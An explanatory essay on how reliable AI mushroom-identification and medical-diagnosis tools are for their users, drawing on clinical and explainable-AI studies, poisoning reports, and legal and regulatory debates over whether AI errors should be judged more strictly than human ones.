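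Suppose 10,000 experienced foragers find 1,000 deadly mushrooms in a season, and each mushroom eaten poisons one person. Without a tool, they eat 2 percent of the mushrooms, so 20 people fall ill. They then start using a tool that misses 5 percent of the deadly mushrooms. They recognise most of the ones it misses, so they eat only 1 percent of the 1,000, and poisonings fall to 10.

The tool also attracts newcomers, who would otherwise have eaten nothing wild. They find deadly mushrooms as often as the experienced foragers do, but they eat everything the tool clears, including the 5 percent of deadly mushrooms it clears by mistake. That is far below the 40 percent that lay users ate by guessing in the earlier example, but every 1,000 newcomers still add 5 poisonings.

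| Newcomers | Poisonings among experienced foragers | Poisonings among newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, no newcomers | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 25 | 35 |

Total poisonings rise once there are more than 2,000 newcomers, or one for every five experienced foragers. That ratio is the drop in experienced foragers' miss rate divided by the newcomers' miss rate, (2% − 1%)/5%. It doesn't depend on how common deadly mushrooms are, as long as both groups find them equally often.

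The result changes if some of the new users would have guessed without the tool. A guesser who switches to the tool eats 5 percent of deadly mushrooms instead of 40 percent, which prevents as many poisonings as seven cautious newcomers add. If 500 of the new users are former guessers, the tool could attract 5,500 cautious newcomers before total poisonings rose.

Experienced foragers can also lose the tool's benefit by trusting it too much. If they stopped checking for themselves and ate everything it cleared, they would eat 5 percent of the deadly mushrooms, and poisonings among them would rise from 20 to 50, even if no newcomers took up foraging.

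### When the public asks a chatbot

The chatbot trial mentioned earlier measured how much of an AI's knowledge reaches its users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants imagined themselves as the patient in scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache. They chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

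When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and the right action 56.3 percent of the time. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

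| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation with participants, although the differences in conversation could be due to chance. All three models lost accuracy in conversation, partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Two participants in the trial described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

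An even larger loss came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of those were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were right, only slightly better than if participants had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Users of a mushroom app that lists several possible species face a similar choice.

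Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The trial took place in 2024, and today's models are much better. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the AI's knowledge and what people do. Simulated users, which Kulveit and colleagues would use during development, predicted the problem poorly. AI programs playing the patient named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to people's scores.

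*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that testing should start earlier, with what a patient knows to mention. Doctors ask questions to find out what patients have left out. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A mushroom app that asked for a photo of the stem base would fill a similar gap, but users could still pick the wrong name from a list.

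### When doctors follow wrong advice

Training does not reliably protect people from wrong AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that poor AI support can mislead clinicians diagnosing skin cancer. But *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which clinicians with AI support were more accurate than either clinicians or AI alone.

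In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 written questions and could revise their answers after seeing an AI's answers and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

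In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of these cases (35 percent). They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the AI, but in only 2 of the other 25. The sources may not fully explain this difference, because physicians who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it. The questions were written, so the 35 percent figure may not apply to pictures of moles. Still, a mushroom app that shows an attractive reference picture of the wrong species could persuade people in a similar way.

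*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were even easier to mislead. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
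|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of this drop comes from losing good advice, because the radiologists did better with correct suggestions than they would have alone. Even so, the study's design resembles how a forager might come to trust an app, which can name ten chanterelles correctly before the forager first shows it a death cap.

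A trial with pathologists found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists gave the AI's wrong answer in 93 of those, but in 81 of the 93 they had already been wrong without it. The AI therefore turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in 12 readings, or 0.2 percent of the total.

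The pathologists were not necessarily better at resisting bad advice than the dermatology physicians. Excluding those 81 readings, a pathologist was initially right and the AI wrong in at most 39. The pathologists switched to the AI's answer in 12 of these, or at least 31 percent. The total harm was small mainly because the AI was seldom wrong.

Lay users may be even easier to mislead. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis with AI, cites research in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong AI recommendations. It also suggests that an AI that agrees with a user's first guess may entrench it, whether or not it is correct. The Wuhan parents, who had picked mushrooms for years and used AI as an extra check, would have been vulnerable to this. An extra check helps only if the person is willing to act on a disagreement and stays careful after an agreement.

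### Explanations and lookalikes

Showing users why the AI chose a name seems to help them decide which mushrooms to pick. Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, sent 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt with an AI app. Those who also saw example pictures and which parts of the picture had influenced the AI made better decisions than those who saw only its answer. Teaching people how the AI worked made no difference, and people who already knew more about mushrooms or AI did no better.

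The benefit also appeared in a more realistic setting. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, had 328 visitors to an Austrian art festival play a similar game on tablets while walking through an artificial forest. Visitors who saw explanations again judged edibility better and picked more sensibly, but their reported trust did not differ, so asking only about trust would have missed the improvement.

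*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of explanation for an AI's mushroom identifications in a study of 501 people. Pictures of the most similar known mushrooms improved decisions the most. Explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or trust a right one, and their effect varied from mushroom to mushroom.

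Of the three, these example pictures are the closest to a list of lookalikes. But if the AI mistakes a death cap for an edible species, the most similar pictures it finds may all show the edible one. A list of lookalikes would still include the death cap, with an instruction to look for a cup at the base of the stem. That would help only if the forager dug up the base and knew what to look for. Foragers might also stop reading the list if it appeared with every mushroom. Nobody in these games could be poisoned, so the players may have taken more risks than they would with a real meal.

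### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

General warnings seem to have a limited effect on how people judge an AI. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 British adults to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw a melanoma score and a reliability score, which was low when the picture was unlike those the AI had learned from. One lesion scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability.

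Some participants first learned that slightly blurring or rotating a picture could change the AI's answer. On about half the measures, they differed from the people given the least information in how well their ratings matched the AI's real performance. Showing people examples of confident or unconfident predictions had no clear effect, and participants' trust did not become better matched to the AI's performance over the 15 lesions. The lesions people saw explained about 31 percent of the differences in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while the introductory information added only about 3 percent.

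Ventura and colleagues measured trust rather than decisions, so a user who rated the AI sensibly might still have ignored a changing mole. Participants also barely distinguished between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate, which suggests that a reliability score needs to come with plain advice on what to do.

An AI that declines to answer can also change users' decisions, but not always for the better. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat imaginary patients, based on real cases, who had trouble breathing. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination of these. After three cases without AI, one group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right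 ones, with a message that the AI deferred to the clinician.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed about 11 more needed treatments per 100 than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the illness, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Clinicians who had used such tools before missed only 2 more per 100 than without AI, while the rest missed 13 more. The two groups also differed in age and profession, so experience may not be the reason for the gap.

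The Michigan pharmacists reacted the other way. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty rejected more bottles, including more correctly filled ones. This may be because an unsure pharmacist holds back the bottle, while an unsure clinician may leave out a treatment. A mushroom app could encourage the safer reaction by displaying "Do not eat this" instead of "No result". Developers would still need to test whether foragers follow the warning, especially those who already believe they have found something edible.

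### Poisonings after app use

For more than a decade, people have been falling ill after using identification apps. An Oregon family went to hospital in 2015 after eating mushrooms that an app had identified, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Using AI To Spot Edible Mushrooms Could Kill You*. Such cases show that app users can be poisoned, but not how often this happens.

Poison centres have noticed mushroom poisonings that followed app misidentifications but have not said how many there are. Hodgson and colleagues wrote in *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* that they had seen more poisonings after apps identified poisonous species as edible, but their abstract gives no count. A French government reply published by the Assemblée nationale reported more than 1,300 mushroom poisonings in the second half of 2020,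 including 29 life-threatening cases and 5 deaths. It attributed "certain cases" to recognition apps. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien later reported that the Paris poison centre had begun a search to find out how large the problem was.

As in Bordeaux, a rise in poisonings elsewhere may have little to do with apps. French cases doubled in the late summer of 2023, and Euronews (2023) linked the rise to rainy weather that had brought the mushroom season forward, though the food agency ANSES also mentioned apps. The poison centre in New South Wales, Australia, took 363 calls about wild mushrooms in 2024, 26 percent more than the year before (UNSW, 2025). If the number of people eating wild mushrooms also grew by 26 percent, the risk to each of them did not change.

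An outbreak in California had plausible causes other than AI identification. CDC's *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (2026) describes 39 cases of amatoxin poisoning between November 2025 and March 2026, including three liver transplants and four deaths. Many of the patients had picked similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. The California Department of Public Health's *Poisonous Mushrooms* adds that deadly species were growing in unprecedented numbers and in unusual places. A good warning tool might have saved some of these people, but only if it worked in their languages and they doubted their own identifications enough to use it.

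Suppose a country has a million foragers and 1,000 poisonings a year, 50 of them after app use. Researchers can't turn those 50 cases into a rate unless they know how many people used an app to decide what to eat.

| Foragers who used an app to decide | Poisonings per 10,000 app users | Poisonings per 10,000 other foragers |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25 | 9.7 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 200,000 | 2.5 | 11.9 |

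The same 50 cases could mean that app users face more than twice the risk of other foragers or about a fifth of it, depending on how many of them eat what they find. Download counts would not show this, because many people use these apps out of curiosity and never eat the mushrooms. Developers could instead ask a random sample of users whether they intend to eat the mushroom, then follow up a week later to find out whether they did.

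Poison centres would have to ask all patients the same questions, even those who do not mention an app. They would need to record the app's name and version, the photograph, the app's exact answer, what the patient did next and how severe the poisoning was. Without the app's answer, they cannot tell whether the app was wrong or the patient ignored a correct warning. Without the severity, a case of overnight vomiting would count the same as one that required a liver transplant.

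A cheaper study could compare poisoned foragers with others who picked in the same woods on the same weekends and stayed well. If 30 percent of the poisoned foragers and 15 percent of the others had relied on an app, the odds of app use would be about 2.4 times as high among the poisoned. Beginners may use apps more and also make more mistakes, so researchers would have to compare people with similar experience.

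To count the poisonings that apps add by attracting newcomers, poison centres would also need to ask each patient whether they would have eaten the mushroom without the app. Patients may blame the app because they are ill, so researchers should compare their answers with what other users say before seeing a result.

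## Whether an AI error should count for more than a human one

Suppose a mushroom inspector and an app each mistakenly judge one in every 100 deadly mushrooms safe to eat. The poison does the same damage whoever made the mistake, yet many people would accept the inspector's record and reject the app's. Some think a machine's error is worse in itself. Others doubt that the app is as accurate in the woods as it was in the test.

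### What people say they would accept

In spring 2025, Arvidsson and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults in Sweden. The study, *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, covered three tasks: assessing chest pain, assessing sore throats and spotting heart attacks on an ECG. For each task, respondents read how well people do now, then gave the largest number of cases that an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

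| Out of 100 patients of each kind | Nurse now | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Other patients referred unnecessarily | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups wanted fewer misses and fewer false alarms, so a developer could not satisfy them just by making the AI more cautious. As with deadly mushrooms, no test could prove that an AI met the public's limit of zero. Only 45 percent of the physicians and 31 percent of the members of the public surveyed replied, and those who did not may have been less demanding.

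These limits imply how much more an AI's miss counts than a nurse's. If someone treats one AI miss as being as bad as *k* human misses, they should accept the AI only when

*k* × AI's miss rate ≤ human miss rate

The physicians' limit of 5 misses, compared with the nurse's 16, implies a *k* of 3.2. No finite *k* produces the public's limit. Both groups would reject an AI that missed 10 emergencies and referred 50 other patients unnecessarily, although it would do better than the nurse on both counts. If the hospital kept the nurse instead, it would miss 6 more emergencies in every 100.

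However, the respondents may not think an AI's miss is 3.2 times as bad as a human's. They may have wanted a safety margin in case the AI did worse in practice than in tests, or seen no point in replacing a nurse with something only slightly better.

When a hospital in Copenhagen started using an AI to look for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, the AI misclassified the first patient. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's surprise at how sceptical it became. The team then asked staff at a morning conference what error rates they would accept from people and from AI on such X-rays. On average, 44 employees, including secretaries as well as radiologists, accepted an error rate of 11.3 percent from people and 6.8 percent from AI.

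The analysis left out a 45th employee, who would have accepted an error rate of 30 percent from people and 80 percent from AI. Including that answer would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. In an earlier test, human readers disagreed with experts 10 to 14 percent of the time, and the AI had an error rate of 13 percent. The staff's limit for people was therefore close to the human rate in that test, but their limit for AI was only about half the AI's rate.

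Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that people forgive coworkers they like, and that an AI has no such goodwill. That may explain the lower limit for AI errors, but it does not justify it, because a wrong diagnosis is no less harmful to the patient when the reader is well liked. Distrust of AI probably also contributes. Only a quarter of the Australian dermatologists surveyed by Partridge and colleagues were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer.

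Lenskjold and colleagues also give a better reason for strictness. People learn from their mistakes, but most AI devices approved in the United States are locked, so they give the same answer to the same X-ray however long they have been in use.

### One flaw, many users

If AI and human error rates are equal, repeating the same error across many users does not change the expected number of misses. An adviser that misses each of *n* deadly mushrooms with probability *p* will miss *np* of them on average, whether or not the errors are related. Yet this repetition is the most common argument for holding AI to a stricter standard: an app that confuses two species endangers every user who finds the deadly one, while an inspector who confuses them endangers the visitors to one station.

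What changes is how much the number varies from year to year. If ρ is the correlation between any two errors, the variance is

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 deadly mushrooms a year and a miss rate of 1 percent, the expected number of misses is 100. If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation is about 10. A correlation of 0.01 between errors raises it to about 100. The table compares three patterns of error with the same average.

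| Who checks the mushrooms | Average misses a year | What happens in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Many inspectors with unrelated errors | 100 | Usually 80 to 120 misses, scattered across species and places |
| An app that always clears one rare deadly species | 100 | About 100 misses, all of that species |
| An app that is perfect except for a faulty update, on average one year in 20 | 100 | No misses in most years, about 2,000 in a bad one |

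The same number of misses can kill more people when they happen close together. Suppose every miss poisons someone, and hospitals can properly treat 200 such patients a year. Of those 200, 10 percent die, but half of any additional patients die. About 10 people die each year with the inspectors, while the faulty update kills 920 in a bad year, or 46 a year on average.

But clustered errors are easier to find and stop. If poison centres traced the first 50 poisonings to the update and the company withdrew it at once, the average would fall from 100 poisonings a year to 2.5. Even if they needed 500 poisonings to trace the cause, the average would be 25. Nobody can correct a thousand inspectors' separate mistakes so quickly. The faulty update is therefore much worse than the inspectors only if poison centres don't record which app patients used, or if the company is slow to act.

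The app that always calls one deadly species safe raises a problem of fairness. Its overall miss rate is 1 percent, but it is 100 percent for foragers in a wood where that species is the only deadly one. A skin cancer tool could likewise be accurate on average but perform poorly for people with dark skin. Separate limits on the miss rate for each important species and group of users would address this problem better than a stricter overall limit.

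Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two advisers each miss 5 percent of deadly mushrooms and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same mushroom about once in 400 times. That rises to about once in 38 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and once in 20 if their errors are identical. A forager who asks two chatbots may be closer to one in 38 than to one in 400. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large, more accurate, or from the same company.

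"Algorithmic monoculture" is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a kind. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan: a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it and still leave society worse off than noisier judges who decide independently. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which deals mainly with hiring, doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere, but finds more merit in the objection that relying on one algorithm provides less information. This objection applies at least to mushrooms, because disagreement between two advisers is a warning not to eat the mushroom, and two copies of one model will rarely disagree.

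Human errors can cluster just as an app's do, for example if every inspector trained from a book with the same wrong picture. The argument from scale is therefore a reason to hold any widely shared source of advice to strict standards and monitor it closely after release, but it does not show that an error is worse because a machine made it.

### Errors no person would make

AI can fail on items that people find easy. One of the mushroom tools described earlier identified a mushroom as an apple. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether people should tolerate an AI that errs as often as humans but makes different mistakes.

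A strange error can be less dangerous than an ordinary one, because users may notice it. Suppose two apps each misidentify 10 of 100 deadly mushrooms. One app gives the names of edible lookalikes, and foragers notice 1 of the 10 mistakes. The other gives absurd names, and foragers notice 9. They would then eat 9 deadly mushrooms with the first app and 1 with the second.

This protection disappears when nobody checks the answer. The Copenhagen hospital let its AI sort patients without immediate supervision, although a specialist read every X-ray later. Existing safeguards may also miss strange errors because people designed them for human ones. For example, a pharmacy might store two similar-looking tablets on different shelves, but that would not help if its AI confused two tablets that look nothing alike.

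A better reason for caution is that strange errors are hard to test for. Testers choose lookalikes that confuse people. If an app misses death caps photographed next to a red basket, its measured miss rate will probably be too low, because the test is unlikely to include such a picture. An inspector is very unlikely to have that weakness, so the inspector's test score is a better guide to performance in the woods.

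This justifies a safety margin, but not permanently counting AI errors for more than human ones. If a regulator suspects that an app's true miss rate could be twice its measured one, it can require the measured rate to be no more than half the inspectors' rate. As evidence from ordinary foragers' photographs accumulates, the regulator can shrink the margin. Someone who thinks an AI error is inherently worse than a human one would keep the stricter limit no matter how good the evidence became.

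### Who answers for the mistake

Many people want a human to be responsible for a diagnosis, even when an AI helps to make it. In a survey of the Danish public, Ploug et al. (2021) found that this mattered more to people than whether the AI could explain its advice or had been tested for discrimination. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy et al., 2024), a review of 44 studies based on interviews and focus groups, quotes a patient who said that the human had to be responsible "because AI is just an aid".

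When nobody is liable, the remaining victims get no compensation, even if an app halves the number of poisonings. Making a company liable would help those victims and give the company a reason to prevent further mistakes.

Human advisers are not always accountable for their mistakes either. Inspectors at Norwegian stations, for example, leave the responsibility with the forager. A forager who accepts that from an inspector cannot consistently reject an app only because its developer does the same.

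Accountability affects how far a regulator should trust an error rate. A developer that is not liable for mistakes has less reason to look for new ones after release, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Until someone is liable, a regulator has a reason to require a larger safety margin.

European lawmakers disagree about whether current rules make it clear enough who is liable. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive. One difficulty is assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to a system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October over bringing such rules back. A Green member argued that we never call a phone charger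 innovative if it explodes in someone's house.

### The case for a lower standard

In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that a medical AI may be worth using even if it is less accurate than people, because it can be cheaper and faster. They compare the AI with the best clinician who is reasonably available, and accept that other considerations can outweigh cost and speed.

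The argument from cost is that a cheaper AI frees money for other care. Suppose a health service replaces some specialists with a slightly less accurate AI and, as a result, 2 more patients die each year. If the savings pay for treatment that saves 5 others, 3 more people survive overall. Mainz and colleagues cite an example that is easier to accept because it involves no loss of accuracy. A study in Singapore estimated that AI could save about 15 million dollars a year in diabetic screening by 2050.

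Their argument about speed uses the case of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection. They cite a system that predicts sepsis a median of 5 hours before the usual signs appear, and research in which each hour of delay raised the risk of death by about 8 percent. In their invented example, doctors and an AI each assess 100 patients.

| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 80 |
| Sepsis missed, and the patient dies | 5 | 10 |
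| Sepsis found too late, and the patient dies | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths | 15 | 10 |

The AI makes twice as many errors of each kind, but 5 fewer patients die. (Mainz and colleagues write that all 100 patients have sepsis, but then there could be no false alarms. The figures work if only some of them have it.)

They argue that speed can make up for lower accuracy when delay does great harm and unnecessary treatment does comparatively little. Delay poses little danger to a forager still deciding whether to eat a mushroom, who can quickly and safely throw it away. Once the forager has eaten it, every hour may matter, and a fast identification could be useful even if an expert would give a more accurate one the next day.

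Moles fall somewhere in between. Suppose a dermatologist would catch 95 of 100 melanomas after a six-month wait, but 10 of those would already have spread. An app that caught 90 immediately would catch more of them before they spread, 90 compared with 85. That advantage would disappear if the people it flagged had to join the same six-month queue, because the delay would remain and the app would add its own misses.

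Mainz and colleagues anticipate several objections. They say their argument is compatible with patients being entitled to a minimum level of accuracy. The savings must also do more medical good than the errors do harm. A harder objection is that the benefits may not go to the people who are harmed. If a hospital used a less accurate AI to detect stomach cancer and spent the savings on treating broken ankles, some patients might die so that many others could recover slightly better.

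Some moral theories would allow a death in exchange for small benefits if the total benefit were large enough, while others hold that no number of small benefits can justify a death. Mainz and colleagues do not choose between these views, but point out that their argument still applies when a hospital accepts less accuracy for mild diseases to treat severe ones better. A village would have a much weaker case for closing its mushroom inspection station and spending the inspector's salary on road signs.

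Neither of Mainz and colleagues' reasons depends on treating a death caused by an AI as less serious. In the sepsis example, each death counts the same, and the AI does better because fewer patients die. They accept a lower standard only for accuracy, a measure that leaves out delay and cost.

### Negligence and the reasonable computer

The law often judges a person's mistake and a machine's mistake differently. In a negligence case, a court asks whether someone acted as a reasonable person would, or, for a professional, as a competent member of the profession would. An inspector who makes an understandable mistake may owe the victim nothing. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even if it took reasonable care.

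Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that holding people liable only for negligence, but machines' makers strictly liable, discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. Suppose inspectors miss 10 of 100 deadly mushrooms, an app misses 5, and each miss poisons one person. If a court finds the inspectors careless in only 2 cases, they pay for only those 2. Under strict liability, the app's developer pays for all 5. The developer pays two and a half times as much compensation even though the app causes half as many poisonings.

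Abbott would apply negligence to a machine that does a person's job if its supplier can show the machine is safer than a reasonable person. A court would judge what the machine did instead of how the company designed it, and the supplier would pay if the machine fell below the standard of care. The disadvantage is that someone poisoned by a "reasonable" mistake would get nothing from the developer, just as they would from a careful inspector who made the same mistake.

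Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge people by what a computer would have done. A dermatologist could then be liable for missing a melanoma that a standard AI would have caught, even if they did their best. Most debates about AI baselines instead assume that people set the standard.

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks a human benchmark is too low for machines that can outperform people. He would call an AI negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined average for people and AI systems doing the same task. This standard would become stricter as good AI spread. For example, if people miss 10 percent of deadly mushrooms and existing apps miss 5 percent, the combined miss rate would fall toward 5 percent as apps made more of the identifications.

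| Share of deadly mushrooms that apps check | Combined miss rate | Verdict on a new app that misses 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | Not negligent |
| 80% | 6% | Negligent |

This approach needs reliable error rates for everyone who does the task, and nobody has these for mushrooms. It could also treat an app unfairly if people bring it harder cases than they bring to inspectors.

Other lawyers see less need for a new standard. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) calls proposals to overturn conventional liability ahistorical and unnecessary for protecting victims. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident. In a paper abstract posted on Robinette's blog, Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the setting.

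### What safety people may expect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products does not use a human baseline. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, even if it is free of charge. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it may not apply to older apps. It also excludes free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

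The Swedish public wanted an AI that missed no emergencies, but a court could still find that people are not entitled to expect perfection. The court would have to consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and what its intended users needed. An app advertised as a way to find edible mushrooms would probably have to be safer than one presented as a nature quiz.

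A small-print warning may not protect the developer. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* explains that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to the injured person. But a court may reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault, for example by ignoring an instruction to check the base of the stem.

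Victims still have to prove that the app was defective and caused the harm, but the rules make this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, possibly including test results. The court must presume a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. A poisoned forager could argue that calling a death cap edible is an obvious malfunction. The developer could reply that even a good app occasionally makes this mistake, so a single case does not prove a defect.

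A tool that only warns about poisonous mushrooms might face stricter expectations than one that only names species, because a court must take into account any failure to prevent damage when that is the product's purpose. Developers might then prefer to sell a species-naming app, even if a warning tool would prevent more poisonings.

The rules also differ from Diamantis's proposal in that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. An app would not be defective just because a rival app missed fewer death caps.

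If an inspector and an app both say the same deadly mushroom is safe to eat, a court may judge them by different tests, because only the app is a product. It may ask whether the inspector was careless, but whether the app was as safe as people could expect. Either could therefore be liable when the other is not, even if no one has decided that AI errors are worse.

### The careful and competent driver

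Britain has written a human baseline for self-driving vehicles into law, though this part of the law is not yet in force. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the government must frame its safety principles so that these vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and their use makes British roads safer overall. The Department for Transport notes that the law already uses this phrase to assess human drivers.

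The baseline for automated vehicles is a higher standard than the average driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that average drivers include people who are distracted, impaired or drunk. Comparisons should therefore use sober, attentive drivers who follow the rules, in similar places and conditions. For mushrooms, the equivalent would be a trained, rested inspector who follows the inspectors' rules, rather than an average of everyone who gives advice about mushrooms online.

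The government rejected a requirement of zero collisions as unrealistic. It also decided against a standard higher than careful and competent driving, partly because nobody had defined one and partly because delay would postpone the safety benefits. Respondents to its earlier call for evidence were divided. According to the Department for Transport's summary, some argued that human benchmarks were unambitious and that people expect more of automated vehicles, as they do of rail and aviation.

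American evidence suggests that self-driving cars can be much safer than ordinary drivers. In 56.7 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to company research that the consultation cites. If careful drivers have half as many such crashes as average ones, Waymo's cars would easily meet the British standard.

The Act compares AI both with experts and with what would happen without it, two of the standards proposed for dangerous lookalikes. Suppose a careful inspector misses 5 of 100 deadly mushrooms. An app that misses 4 would beat the inspector but still fail the Act's test of overall safety if it attracted so many newcomers that total poisonings rose. An app that misses 10 would fail the comparison with the inspector, even if it halved poisonings among people who now guess.

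To ensure accountability, the Act also requires every authorised vehicle to have a named company or person responsible for keeping it safe, who must have a good reputation and enough money to meet their obligations. Under the draft principles, self-driving vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, which addresses the problem of hidden groups.

The draft principles describe behaviour that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards and driving only within the vehicle's limits. The government has not set a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Too few self-driving vehicles operate in Britain to show whether they would meet one. BIBA (2026), a British insurance brokers' association, reports that the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026 and that Parliament should receive the final statement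 next year.

A regulator could test a mushroom app in a similar way, by checking whether it asks for a picture of the stem base and refuses to call a mushroom safe when it cannot identify the species. This would take dozens of mushrooms instead of the 30,000 needed to show a very low miss rate. But an app could pass all these checks and still mistake a destroying angel for an edible white mushroom.
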